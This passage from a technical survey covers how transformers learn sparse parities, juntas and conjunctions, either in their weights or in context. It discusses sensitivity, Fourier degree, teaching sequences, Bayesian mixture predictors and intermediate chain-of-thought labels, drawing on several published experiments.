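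The successes are limited to short strings and few functions. Mamba and the hybrids solved parities of two bits out of ten, and training on the six-task mixtures extended this to parities of three bits out of ten, a class of 120 functions. Training covered every function used in the tests, so a network could have learned to compare the examples with a stored list of parities instead of learning a method that would work on new ones.

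## One fixed junta: learning in the weights compared with learning from the prompt

A transformer trained only on prompts from Parity-(10,2) stays near chance, but one trained on examples of a single fixed parity can learn it even when the parity uses four of 40 bits. When the function is fixed, the network can store the positions of the relevant variables in its weights.

In an early result from 2021, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed function, the parity of three hidden bits in strings of 10, 15 and 20 bits, with new strings in every batch. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while, then dropped abruptly as the network reached perfect classification.

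Edelman and colleagues also showed how a transformer can represent any k-junta when each bit has its own position in the input. Attention heads give nearly all their weight to the k relevant positions, and the feedforward network stores a label for each of the $2^k$ patterns of those bits. For transformers with bounded weights, they proved that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the string length. In a test with the AND of three hidden bits out of 400, a transformer overfitted 100 examples but learned the rule from 200, although there are 10.6 million possible sets of three bits. The proof doesn't cover training time. They left open why gradient descent finds a sparse parity at all, since the known lower bounds suggest that a learner must do something close to exhaustive search.

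### Sparse parities, majorities and random juntas

In a 2022 study, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs on a wider range of fixed functions. Their transformers read each bit of a string as one token and gave the label at an extra token. The networks had up to six layers, and the researchers searched over widths, learning rates and other settings to pick the best model of each kind for each dataset. Some training sets contained wrong labels, but the test labels were always correct.

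| Fixed function | Bits | Wrong training labels | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | none, or 5–20% | learn it | near chance on new strings |
| Parity of all bits | 40 | none | struggle to fit even the training set | learn it |
| Majority of 5 bits | 50–200 | 10–30% | near-perfect | below 75% on the longer strings |
| A single bit | 100–700 | 10–30% | near-perfect | below 75% on the longer strings |
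| Random 5-juntas | 50 | 10% | perfect on all ten functions | struggle to pass 75% |

The LSTMs reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data even where they failed on new strings, so they had memorised the examples. Dropout and weight penalties didn't help. On strings of 20 bits, both kinds of network could learn both kinds of parity, so the contrast depends on string length.

For Parity-(40,4), each training set held 30,000 strings. There are 91,390 possible sets of four bits, and by the calculation used earlier for smaller parities, about 24 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. The transformers could learn the parity from 2,500 examples in fewer than 10,000 training steps, but overfitted in every run with 1,000 examples. Gradient descent therefore needed roughly 40 to 100 times as many examples as the optimal learner. In a larger set of runs, two-layer transformers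 succeeded within 20,000 steps from more than 75 of 100 random initialisations. All these successes used the Adam optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent failed with both kinds of network.

The transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings even when between 5 and 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. If 10 per cent of 30,000 labels are wrong, the true parity agrees with about 27,000 of them, while any other parity agrees with about 15,000. The right parity therefore fits the data far better than any other, and the difficulty is in finding it. The transformers' accuracy on the noisy training set levelled off at the proportion of correct labels, as expected of a network that has learned the rule without memorising the errors. In some runs, the network also memorised the errors after much longer training.

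On small training sets, the transformers often fitted some of the training data long before their accuracy on new strings improved, a delay known as grokking. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined this delay in several tasks, including a fixed three-bit parity on 40 bits. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the two labels using the network's internal representation. The separation improved gradually, and a substantial part of the improvement came before test accuracy suddenly rose, so a network can make progress while its test accuracy stays flat.

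To make a random junta, Bhattamishra and colleagues chose k positions at random and gave each of the $2^k$ patterns on those positions (32 for k = 5) a random label. The transformers learned all ten of the random 5-juntas on 50 bits despite the wrong labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues could enumerate the functions for k = 3 at the same length, and they report that transformers learned every one.

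Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well at a larger size, with 100 bits and k = 5. They discuss this failure in connection with sparse parities, and it probably doesn't apply to majorities, which the transformers learned at 200 bits. A parity of five bits out of 100 has about 75 million candidate subsets, roughly 800 times as many as Parity-(40,4).

### Sensitivity

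Bhattamishra and colleagues chose these functions because they have low sensitivity. They divide the average sensitivity defined earlier by the string length, which gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string changes the label. This probability is 1 for the parity of all bits, about 0.5 for a random function of all the bits, 0.1 for Parity-(40,4), and 0.05 on average for a random 5-junta on 50 bits.

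Untrained transformers tend to compute functions of low sensitivity. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs drawn the same way. About one random LSTM in 30,000 computed the parity of all the bits in five-bit strings, but none of ten million random transformers did. With the smaller random weights used in practice, both kinds of network start with low sensitivity, though the transformers' is still somewhat lower.

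Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. The functions the networks computed became more sensitive during training, but when the training error reached zero, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Sensitivity also rose during training on the sparse functions, where the transformers ended at the sensitivity of the target function, while the LSTMs that overfitted ended well above it.

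In another experiment, each network had to learn both kinds of parity. The first bit of a 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. The transformers were almost perfect on the examples labelled by four-bit parity and stayed at 50 per cent on the rest. The LSTMs did the reverse, failing on four-bit parity even though they fitted all 15,000 training examples.

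These results suggest that transformers favour functions of low sensitivity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that this bias does not directly explain why they learn sparse parities. It also can't explain why transformers fail to learn two-bit parity from prompts, because that function is less sensitive than the random 5-juntas they learn in the weights. Flipping each input bit in turn changes the label twice for a two-bit parity and 2.5 times on average for a random 5-junta.

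One of their negative results is closer to the in-context task. They inserted a filler symbol at random places in each string without telling the network, so the third bit, for example, could be at the third position in one string and the seventh in another. The function of the remaining bits never changed. On parities of five bits, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally, and both generalised well only when the sequences were shorter than about 40 symbols. Transformers did better only when the length varied very little. The transformers' earlier advantage therefore seems to depend on the relevant bits staying in the same place, though the fillers also force the network to count.

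### Positions named in the input

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. In its Sparse-Parity task, the label is the XOR of the bits at two or three hidden positions that stay fixed throughout training. In Index-Parity, each input lists two or three positions after the string, and the label is the XOR of the bits at those positions. If the string 10110010 is followed by 3 and 6, the label is 1 XOR 0 = 1. If the same string is followed by 3 and 4, the label is 1 XOR 1 = 0.

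Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits, with training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples. They ran five random seeds for each size of training set and counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one run reached 95 per cent accuracy. By this standard, the transformers learned Sparse-Parity but not Index-Parity. On Sparse-Parity, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each length from 64 bits upwards.

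The transformers learned to return the symbol at a single named position for every string length, and they could compute the XOR of fixed positions, so neither looking up a bit nor computing an XOR explains this failure on its own. When the label was the AND or the OR of the named bits, the longest strings they succeeded on ranged from 16 to 64 bits, depending on the version, and more data seemed to help.

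A partial solution lowers the loss for AND but not for XOR. For the AND of two named bits, Altabaa and colleagues made each bit 1 about 71 per cent of the time, so that both labels were equally common. A network that looks up one of the two bits and copies it is right 79 per cent of the time, so training can reinforce the first look-up before the second one works. For XOR, either bit alone gives no information about the label, so looking it up lowers the loss only once the network also finds the other bit and combines the two.

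The in-context task has the same difficulty, and in both tasks the relevant variables change from one input to the next, so the weights can't store their positions.

| | Fixed sparse parity | Index-Parity | Sparse parity in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one string, a token for each bit | one string, a token for each bit, then a separator and the positions | many labelled strings, a single vector for each |
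| Relevant variables | the same in every input | named in each input | inferred from each prompt's examples |
| Training alone on the task | can succeed | failed | failed |

Index-Parity requires no search for the variables, because the input specifies them. If a transformer still fails, search can't be the only source of difficulty when the variables change. But Index-Parity puts the bits at separate positions, so attention must fetch them before the network can combine them. The in-context experiments put all the bits of a string in one vector, so a feedforward network can compute the XOR of any two without attention. A transformer could therefore learn one task and fail on the other.

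The failure on Index-Parity may also reflect short training. Every run lasted 2,048 steps at a single learning rate, while the successful transformers on Parity-(40,4) often trained for several times as long. Transformers rarely learned Sparse-Parity on 64-bit strings, although three relevant bits out of 64 have only 41,664 candidate subsets, fewer than Parity-(40,4) has. Their failure on the parity of all bits is even more surprising. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, they got only 50 to 59 per cent of training labels right, although only 256 different strings exist and each appeared about 256 times. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers can learn this function on strings of up to 20 bits. The training procedure of Altabaa and colleagues therefore fails on functions that transformers can learn with other procedures, and longer training might also solve Index-Parity.

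Altabaa and colleagues attribute several of their transformers' failures to training. The transformers could not learn to tell whether a named edge appears in a list of edges when only the final answer had a label, but they learned it when each edge had its own label and the question came first. Altabaa and colleagues did not try a similar change on Index-Parity. They also tested a criterion from Hahn and Rofin, who predict that a function is hard for transformers if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the string length. The criterion correctly predicts the failure on the parity of all bits but predicts no difficulty for Index-Parity, where flipping a bit of the string changes the answer only at the two or three named positions.

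### Random juntas in context and Fourier degree

There is almost no direct evidence on how transformers learn random juntas from a prompt. Bhattamishra and colleagues used random truth tables only in experiments where a transformer learns one fixed function in its weights. Published in-context experiments on sparse functions appear to use only named families, mainly parities and disjunctions, where the form of the truth table is known in advance. The closest exception is the decision trees of Garg and colleagues, which test the signs of real-valued inputs and have random values at their leaves.

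Success on named families doesn't show how a transformer would do on random tables, because some truth tables give a learner much more help than others. Fourier analysis provides a way to grade them. Write the bit 0 as 1 and the bit 1 as −1, for inputs and labels alike, so that XOR becomes multiplication. Every Boolean function is then a weighted sum of products of bits:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[f(x)\prod_{i\in S} x_i\Big]$$

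The sum runs over all subsets S of the variables. The Fourier coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the correlation between the label and the parity of the bits in S, and its degree is the number of bits in S. The coefficient of the empty set only measures how common each label is, so the grade of a function is the lowest degree above 0 with a nonzero coefficient. At least one bit correlates with the label when the grade is 1, but no single bit does when it is 2, so a learner that looks for correlations has to try pairs.

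As an example, take the function that gives 1 when three bits are all equal. If every bit of a string flips, the label stays the same but $x_1$ changes sign, so the contributions of the two strings to $\hat f(\{1\})$ cancel. The same argument applies to the other two bits, so all three coefficients of degree 1 are zero. For the pair {1, 2}, consider the eight rows of the truth table. In the four rows where $x_1 = x_2$, the product $x_1x_2$ is 1, while f is −1 in two rows and 1 in the other two, which adds up to zero. In the remaining four rows the product is −1 and f is 1, which adds up to −4. The coefficient is therefore −4/8, or −1/2, and by symmetry the other pairs have the same value:

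$$f(x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_3 - \tfrac12 x_2x_3$$

The function has grade 2, like the XOR of two bits, although it is not a parity. A majority of three bits has grade 1 and the XOR of three bits has grade 3. The 256 truth tables on three bits divide as follows:

| Lowest nonzero degree | Number of tables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | AND, OR, majority |
| 2 | 14 | XOR of two of the bits, "all equal" |
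| 3 | 2 | XOR of all three and its negation |
| none | 2 | always 0, always 1 |

A table filled by coin flips is therefore rarely hard. With three variables, 93 per cent of tables have grade 1. With five, only about one table in a thousand has no correlation with any individual bit, so the ten random 5-juntas that the transformers learned almost certainly all had grade 1. The evidence that transformers can learn harder tables in the weights comes from the parities and from the enumeration at k = 3, which should include the 16 non-constant tables without single-bit correlations.

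A similar count of factors shows how much weaker the training signal is in context. For one fixed parity of two bits, the product of those bits equals the label in every example, a correlation of 1. In Parity-(10,2), the hidden pair changes between prompts. The smallest product that uses an earlier example has five factors: the example's label, two of its bits and the same two bits of the query. This product equals the query's label when those two positions are the hidden pair and is uncorrelated with it otherwise, so the correlation over all prompts is only 1/45. Products of two query bits alone also have a correlation of 1/45, but they don't use the examples and lead only to the plateau at 55 per cent. A network trained on prompts therefore has to find many weak five-factor patterns instead of one strong two-factor pattern, though the five-factor patterns can share the computation that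 compares strings.

An experiment with random juntas in context could separate the search for the relevant variables from learning the truth table. With ten bits and k = 3, one model would train on prompts where the relevant variables are always the first three bits and only the table changes. The weights could then store the positions. If all 256 tables are equally likely, the best possible accuracy after t examples is

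$$1 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac78\right)^{t}$$

because the learner knows the answer if the query's pattern on the three bits has appeared before and must guess otherwise. This gives 87 per cent after ten examples and about 97 per cent after 20. A second model would train on prompts where both the variables and the table change. Its best possible accuracy is lower early in the prompt, because the examples must also identify the variables. If the first model followed its optimal curve and the second fell well short of its own, the search would be the problem. Parity-(10,3) covers the remaining case, where the table stays fixed and the variables change.

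The second model's accuracy could then be broken down by grade. If it learned majorities but stalled on both "all equal" and XOR, the missing single-bit correlations would be a better explanation than a difficulty specific to parities. A constant answer is right 75 per cent of the time on "all equal" but only 50 per cent of the time on XOR, so the raw accuracies would not be directly comparable. The mixture might also make the harder tables easier to learn. Kim and colleagues found that training on other tasks gets a transformer past the plateau in learning parities, and here 238 of the 256 tables would have single-bit correlations.

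The grade measures only how hard the first relevant variable is to find. The function "$x_1$ AND ($x_2$ XOR $x_3$)" has grade 1 because $x_1$ correlates with the label. But among strings where $x_1$ is 1, the label is $x_2$ XOR $x_3$, and neither bit alone correlates with it. A learner that has found $x_1$ must still learn this two-bit parity, and until it does, it can do no better than always answering 0, which is right 75 per cent of the time. To catch such cases, the experiment would also have to grade what remains of each table after fixing the variables that are easy to find.

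## Chosen examples: teaching sequences and the two algorithms for conjunctions

In the experiments so far, chance decides which strings a prompt contains. If someone who knows the hidden function picks the strings, far fewer can be enough. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call a list of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a function if no other function in the class fits it. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples needed for the function that is hardest to teach:

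$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{f \in C}\ \min_{T \text{ teaches } f} |T|$$

How hard a function is to teach depends on the rest of its class. For example, one class contains the function on five bits that always gives 1 and the 32 functions that give 0 on exactly one string. Each of the 32 needs only one example, the string on which it gives 0. Teaching the constant function takes all 32 strings, because each example rules out only one alternative.

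### Sequences for conjunctions and parities

The sequence for a conjunction of k literals starts with two positive examples. Both make every literal of the rule true, but the irrelevant bits are all 0 in the first and all 1 in the second. Then come k negative examples, each a copy of the first string with one relevant bit flipped. For "$x_2$ AND NOT $x_5$" on five bits, this gives four examples:

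| String | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 01000 | 1 | the rule can't contain x1, ¬x2, x3, x4 or x5 |
| 11110 | 1 | it can't contain ¬x1, ¬x3 or ¬x4 either |
| 00000 | 0 | it must contain x2 |
| 01001 | 0 | it must contain ¬x5 |

Goldman and Kearns prove that no shorter sequence works. The sequence has k + 2 examples, except when the rule contains all n variables. Its two positive strings are then the same, so n + 1 examples are enough.

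A sparse parity of k bits can be taught with k strings. Each has a 1 at one relevant bit and 0 everywhere else, so its label is 1. For example, the teaching sequence for the parity of bits 2 and 5 is 01000, 00001. These strings are enough because every function in the class uses exactly k bits. In the class of all parities, other bits could also be relevant, so the teacher has to show all n single-bit strings.

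The table compares these lengths with the number of random examples needed, as calculated earlier.

| Hidden function | Teaching sequence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 8 literals on 28 bits | 10 | about 33 |
| Parity-(20,3) | 3 | 17 |
| Any parity on 20 bits | 20 | 27 |

### Accuracy after a teaching sequence

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that open with a teaching sequence and continue with random strings. The target functions were conjunctions, disjunctions, 3-term DNFs, 3-clause CNFs and sparse parities on strings of up to 75 bits. From the end of the teaching sequence onwards, accuracy was at or close to 100 per cent on all five classes. With random examples alone, transformers levelled off at about 95 per cent on DNFs and CNFs and stayed near chance on parities. The comparison excludes the teaching sequence itself because nearly all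 its labels are the same, so a constant answer would score almost perfectly there.

The length of the teaching sequence varies with the rule. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested lengths that were unusual in training by changing the share of variables in 75-bit conjunctions from 30 per cent to 15 or 60 per cent, which gives sequences of about 13 or 47 examples. The model did just as well. It could work out the length from the first two strings, since they agree only on the relevant bits.

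A feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the teaching sequence alone did not predict accurately, and needed many more examples. The sequence rules out every conjunction except the target, but the network can also represent functions that aren't conjunctions.

For each term of a DNF, the teacher shows one string in which only that term's variables are 1, then copies of it, each with a different one of those bits set to 0. Goldman and Kearns prove that this sequence identifies a DNF without negated variables if the learner knows the number of terms. If negations are allowed, it no longer identifies the function. For example, on four bits, the sequence for "$x_1$ AND $x_3$" is 1010, 0010 and 1000, but "$x_1$ AND $x_3$ AND NOT $x_2$" also fits these strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the construction only for DNFs without negations.

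### Reading a parity from its teaching sequence

No learner can reliably identify a function in Parity-(20,3) from fewer than 11 random examples, by the earlier count of bits. The teaching sequence has only three examples, so most of the information must come from the choice of strings.

A learner can identify the function in two ways. If it treats the strings as random, it learns from the labels. Only 3 in 20 of the candidate subsets contain a given bit, so a label of 1 on a single-bit string rules out 85 per cent of the class. The second example leaves 2 in 19 of the remaining candidates, and the third leaves 1 in 18, which is a single function. A learner that knows how the prompts are built can instead ignore the labels, which are always 1, and read the relevant bits directly from the strings.

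Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude codes of this kind, which they call "collusion" between teacher and learner. They therefore require a teaching sequence to work for every learner that picks a function in the class that is consistent with the examples. The parity sequences meet this requirement, but a transformer can still learn the code because the same program generates the opening of every training prompt.

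Decoding takes little computation. An attention head can combine the first k strings into a vector s that has a 1 at each relevant bit. With r(z) = max(0, z) as before, the next feedforward network computes

$$r(s_i + x_i - 1)$$

for every bit $x_i$ of the query, which is 1 if the bit is relevant and set, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values is the number of relevant bits that are 1, and the label is 1 if that number is odd. For k = 3 the sum has only four possible values, so a few hidden units can turn it into the label. The network never has to compare candidate parities.

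A transformer can therefore learn to compute the XOR of the relevant variables when the prompt identifies them, even though the variables change from prompt to prompt and training supplies only final labels. Its failure on random examples is a failure to find the variables. So the failure on Index-Parity, where the input also specifies the relevant positions, doesn't reflect a general inability to use identified variables.

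Learning a parity means working out from the labels which bits to XOR. Computing the XOR of bits that have already been named is easier, and a model could score 100 per cent after these teaching sequences without using any of the labels in the prompt.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also shuffled the teaching examples among the random ones. On Parity-(20,3), transformers then did no better than with random examples alone. The three informative strings were still in the prompt, and they are easy to recognise because each has exactly one 1, which happens only about once in 52,000 random 20-bit strings. A learner that used the labels to eliminate candidates would also have succeeded, wherever the strings appeared. The transformers' success seems to depend on the teaching sequence being in a known place.

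Two changes to the prompts would show whether a model uses the labels. One is to label the three single-bit strings 0 at test time. A consistent learner would infer that those bits are irrelevant, but the change would not affect a model that only decodes the strings. The other is to train on prompts that open with all 20 single-bit strings in a fixed order. These strings would be the same for every function, so only the labels could identify the relevant bits.

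### Cross-tests on conjunctions

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested each model on 50-bit conjunctions, using the kind of prompt it had not trained on. A typical 50-bit conjunction has 15 literals and a teaching sequence of 17 examples.

The model trained on random examples did not benefit fully from teaching sequences. It became accurate only after further random examples. Exactly one conjunction fits a complete teaching sequence, so any learner that sticks to conjunctions consistent with the examples would make no errors after it. Valiant's elimination algorithm would have the right rule after just the two positive strings, and the optimal learner for random prompts would put all its weight on that rule by the end of the sequence. The transformer must therefore be using a different algorithm on these prompts, although its learning curve on random examples is close to that of elimination.

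This fits the earlier finding that the transformer often drops a variable only after several positive examples. Teaching sequences are also unlike its training prompts, because only two of the 17 labels are positive and the negative strings are nearly identical. The model may follow a rule that is close to elimination on typical prompts but fails on unusual ones.

The model trained on teaching sequences did badly on random examples. If it treats every bit on which the first two strings agree as relevant, it will pick about half of the bits in a random prompt, most of them wrongly. This failure is not evidence against a Bayesian account, because a prompt that opens with ordinary random strings has probability zero under the training distribution for every conjunction. The optimal learner for that distribution therefore makes no prediction.

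The cross-tests show that transformers trained on different prompts learn different procedures for the same function class. Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained a single transformer on 28-bit conjunctions, with a teaching sequence at the start of half the prompts. It matched each specialised model on the kind of prompt that model was trained on. They conclude that a transformer can learn "two distinct learning algorithms" and use whichever suits the examples.

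### One predictor or two algorithms

Elimination alone could explain the accuracies, since it would be right after a teaching sequence and would need about 33 random examples. The evidence for a second algorithm therefore has to come from the cross-tests. A model trained only on random prompts doesn't exploit teaching sequences, so the network must have learned something more from the mixture. But this could be one better procedure that handles both kinds of prompt.

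The optimal learner for the mixture is such a procedure. It treats the prompt type as one more unknown, alongside the conjunction. Let w be the probability, given the prompt, that it opens with a teaching sequence. The predicted probability of label 1 for a string x is then

$$p(x) = w\,p_{\text{teach}}(x) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{random}}(x)$$

where the two terms on the right are the optimal predictions for each type. Nothing has to choose between algorithms, because Bayes' rule adjusts w as the strings arrive. It adjusts quickly. In a teaching sequence, no bit is 1 in the first string and 0 in the second, and two random 28-bit strings satisfy this only about once in 3,000 pairs. After a complete teaching sequence the value of w no longer matters, since both terms give the same answer.

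On the prompts that Bhattamishra and colleagues used for testing, a network with two algorithms and a switch would be almost indistinguishable from this predictor. Telling them apart takes prompts whose type is unclear, and the first string can already provide one. In a teaching sequence, a bit of the first string is 1 only if its variable appears in the rule without negation, which happens 15 per cent of the time. In a random prompt it is 1 half the time. The first label is always 1 in a teaching sequence and 1 about 30 per cent of the time otherwise. For an even mixture, these rates fix what the Bayesian predictor should do before it has seen any label:

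| Ones in the first string (of 28 bits) | Value of w | Predicted probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 94% | 96% |
| 8 | 73% | 81% |
| 9 | 32% | 52% |
| 10 | 8% | 35% |

A switch with a fixed threshold would instead jump from about 100 to 30 per cent. The Bayesian predictor's output should also depend on the training mixture. If only one training prompt in ten had a teaching sequence, the prediction for a string with eight 1s would fall from 81 to 46 per cent.

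Another test would check whether the network stops using the teaching procedure when a later string doesn't fit it. Suppose a prompt opens with the two positive strings of a teaching sequence for eight literals. The third string violates one of those literals and has random values at the other 20 bits. A network that kept using the teaching procedure would answer 0. But no teaching sequence continues this way, so the Bayesian predictor rules out that hypothesis and treats the first two strings as ordinary examples. It then gives label 1 a probability of about 90 per cent, because few random strings satisfy seven of the eight literals, so this one is more likely to have been altered to satisfy the hidden rule.

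### Tests on outputs and activations in other discrete tasks

No one seems to have run such tests on the conjunction model, but others have run comparable experiments on sequences of symbols. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols, without marking which family each sequence came from. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of a single Bayesian predictor that weights the three families by their posterior probabilities. After four symbols, the loss of their four-layer models exceeded the predictor's by only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits in two runs.

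Like the mixture experiment on conjunctions, this comparison uses prompts of the kinds seen in training. Feder and Urbanke also tested models trained on a single family under changed conditions, after calculating how the Bayesian predictor would respond. In one family, each symbol stands for a pair of independent components. They calculated that with the symbols scrambled, the predictor's excess loss would approach 2.237 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits after 1,024 symbols. When they changed the source partway through a sequence, changing both components should have added 0.345 bits of loss in total, twice as much as changing one, and they measured 0.350. They point out that any predictor that treats the two components separately and alike would show this doubling, so that result is weaker evidence for a Bayesian procedure. They also caution that agreement in loss does not establish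 that a network computes a posterior.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes a related comparison on a task of drawing balls from urns. It compares a transformer's predictions with those of a memorising predictor, a generalising predictor, and a Bayesian model that assigns a probability to each of these two predictors.

Comparisons of outputs can't settle how a network arrives at them. A network might compute w in one place, run two separate circuits and blend their answers, which would reproduce the table above exactly. To find out, one has to intervene on the activations. The researchers behind *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* did this with two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with ten states. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the predictions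 changed. The connections that mattered differed between networks that had memorised the training chains and networks that generalised to new ones:

- In the generalising networks, the second attention layer looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them.
- In the memorising networks, it averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector, from which the last feedforward block works out the prediction.

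When the researchers copied this vector from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another's, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Further analysis suggests that the vector represents the posterior over the training chains. In this case, the network weighs the candidates and selects one in the same operation. A simplified model of the averaging circuit can also produce the optimal predictions for new chains in some settings, so two different mechanisms could give the same outputs.

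The same methods would apply to the transformer trained on both kinds of conjunction prompt. If it has a separate procedure for teaching sequences, some connections should matter only on those prompts and others only on random ones. If it also has a switch, copying the switch's activations from a teaching prompt into a random prompt should make the network wrongly treat every bit on which the first two strings agree as relevant. Separate circuits would support the claim of two algorithms, but they wouldn't rule out the Bayesian account, because its formula is also a weighted sum of two predictors. The test with the first string could then measure whether the strength of the switch follows w.

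## Intermediate labels and held-out functions

A teaching sequence reveals the relevant variables through the choice of strings. Intermediate labels reveal them through the labels instead: the strings stay random, but each one comes with the partial results of the calculation as well as the final label. For a sparse parity with hidden positions $i_1, \ldots, i_k$, the partial results are the running XORs

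$$z_1 = x_{i_1}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} \oplus x_{i_t}$$

and the last one, $z_k$, is the ordinary label. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on such prompts in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. For the query, the model writes out its own running XORs and can read each one back before it produces the next. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

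Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5:

| String | z1 = x2 | z2 = x2 ⊕ x3 | z3 = x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x5 (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that sees only the last column has to find three bits whose XOR is 1, 0, 0, 0 down the rows. Of the ten possible triples, only {2, 3, 5} fits. With all three columns, the learner can find one bit at a time. The first column is 1, 1, 1, 0, which matches only bit 2. The XOR of the first two columns is 0, 1, 0, 0, which matches only bit 3. The XOR of the last two is 0, 0, 1, 0, which matches only bit 5.

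On five bits this saves no computation, because 15 tests of single bits replace ten tests of triples. With seven hidden positions in strings of 15 bits, however, 105 tests of single bits replace 6,435 tests of subsets. The number of examples needed falls much less. By the calculation used earlier for parities, about 20 random examples are almost always enough with final labels alone, and about 14 with running XORs.

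The running XORs also strengthen the training signal. For Parity-(10,2), the smallest product that uses an earlier example has five factors and a correlation of 1/45 with the query's label. For seven hidden positions out of 15, the same kind of product has 15 factors (the example's label, seven of its bits and the same seven bits of the query) and a correlation of 1/6,435. With running XORs, the product for the first step has only three factors (the example's first partial result, one of its bits and the same bit of the query). Products for later steps have five, because they also include the previous partial results of the example and the query. If all positions are equally likely at each step, the correlation is always 1/15.

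### Training and testing on different functions

Abedsoltan and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 with three layers and one attention head, and gave it 40 labelled examples before the query. They divided both the functions and the bit strings into training and test sets, so that they could measure accuracy on functions not used in training. In one set of experiments, the strings had 15 bits and the number of hidden positions ranged from three to seven. In another, the number of hidden positions stayed at three and the strings had 10, 15 or 20 bits.

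Without intermediate labels, the transformer stayed near chance on the held-out functions. It also failed on the functions it had trained on. With intermediate labels, about 122 training functions were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy on held-out functions, whatever the number of hidden positions:

| Hidden positions (of 15) | Functions in the class | Share covered by 122 training functions |
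|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 27% |
| 4 | 1,365 | 9% |
| 5 | 3,003 | 4% |
| 6 | 5,005 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 6,435 | 1.9% |

The number of training functions needed grew roughly in proportion to n ln n, where n is the string length. The figure of 122 is 3n ln n for 15-bit strings. The same formula gives 69 functions for 10 bits and 180 for 20 bits, while the class grows from 120 functions at 10 bits to 455 at 15 bits and 1,140 at 20 bits.

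A network can't get such results by matching a new function to a similar one from training. Any two different parities agree on only half of all strings, even if their subsets share all but one position, so a learner that compared the examples with a stored list of 122 functions would soon rule them all out. In this respect, the result is stronger than the successes of Mamba and of training on mixed tasks, where the test functions had also appeared in training.

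Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled parities "uniformly from the set of all such functions" and drew new functions from the same distribution at every training step. They reserved none for testing, so their transformer failed on functions it had seen many times. The control run without intermediate labels is consistent with this, since it also failed on its own training functions. Abedsoltan and colleagues contradict this account in their introduction, where they write that Bhattamishra and colleagues also held functions out of training. That would make the earlier parity failure a failure to generalise to new functions.

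That control is less informative for the larger subsets. With seven hidden positions out of 15, the earlier three-layer construction would need 6,435 coordinates, which is probably too many for a small transformer, so a lack of capacity could contribute to the failure there. It can't explain the failure on two-bit parities, which continued in much larger networks.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also recovered the hidden positions from the trained network's internal vectors using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those vectors. This is consistent with the network identifying one position per step and then applying it to the query. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, so the network may not use it.

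### Why about D ln D training functions can be enough

Abedsoltan and colleagues describe a task as a chain of T operations, each chosen from D alternatives, which gives $D^T$ possible tasks. When the labels for a sparse parity include the running XORs, the operation at each step is "XOR the current value with bit i", so D is the string length n and T is the number of hidden positions k. When the labels include only the final result, choosing the whole subset counts as a single operation, so D is $\binom{n}{k}$ and T is 1.

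Some learner can provably solve all $D^T$ tasks after training on about $D \ln D$ of them. During training, it lists the operations that occur at each step. Given examples of a new task, it goes through the chain step by step and picks the listed operation that best fits the examples. It can fail if a list is missing an operation or if the examples don't distinguish two operations. The second risk shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

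A short calculation shows where $D \ln D$ comes from. If each training task uses a random operation at each step, a particular operation is still missing from its list after N tasks with probability $(1-1/D)^N$, which is at most $e^{-N/D}$. There are DT combinations of operation and step, so

$$\Pr[\text{some list is incomplete}] \le D\,T\,e^{-N/D}$$

For D = 15, this bound falls to 5 per cent after 102 training tasks when T = 3 and after 115 when T = 7. The number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with chain length, which is consistent with the finding that about 122 training functions were enough for every subset size.

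The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Each step has a finite family of operations, and different operations produce distinguishable outputs.
- The training tasks are a uniform, independent sample of the class.
- The learner gets unlimited examples of each training task, so it can determine the operations exactly.

The proof shows that a suitable learner exists but puts no limit on how much computation the learner uses. Only the experiments address whether gradient descent leads a transformer to such a learner.

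The expression $D^T$ also overstates the number of parities. With 15 bits and seven steps, it gives 171 million chains, but many repeat a bit or list the same bits in another order. There are only 6,435 distinct parities of seven bits.

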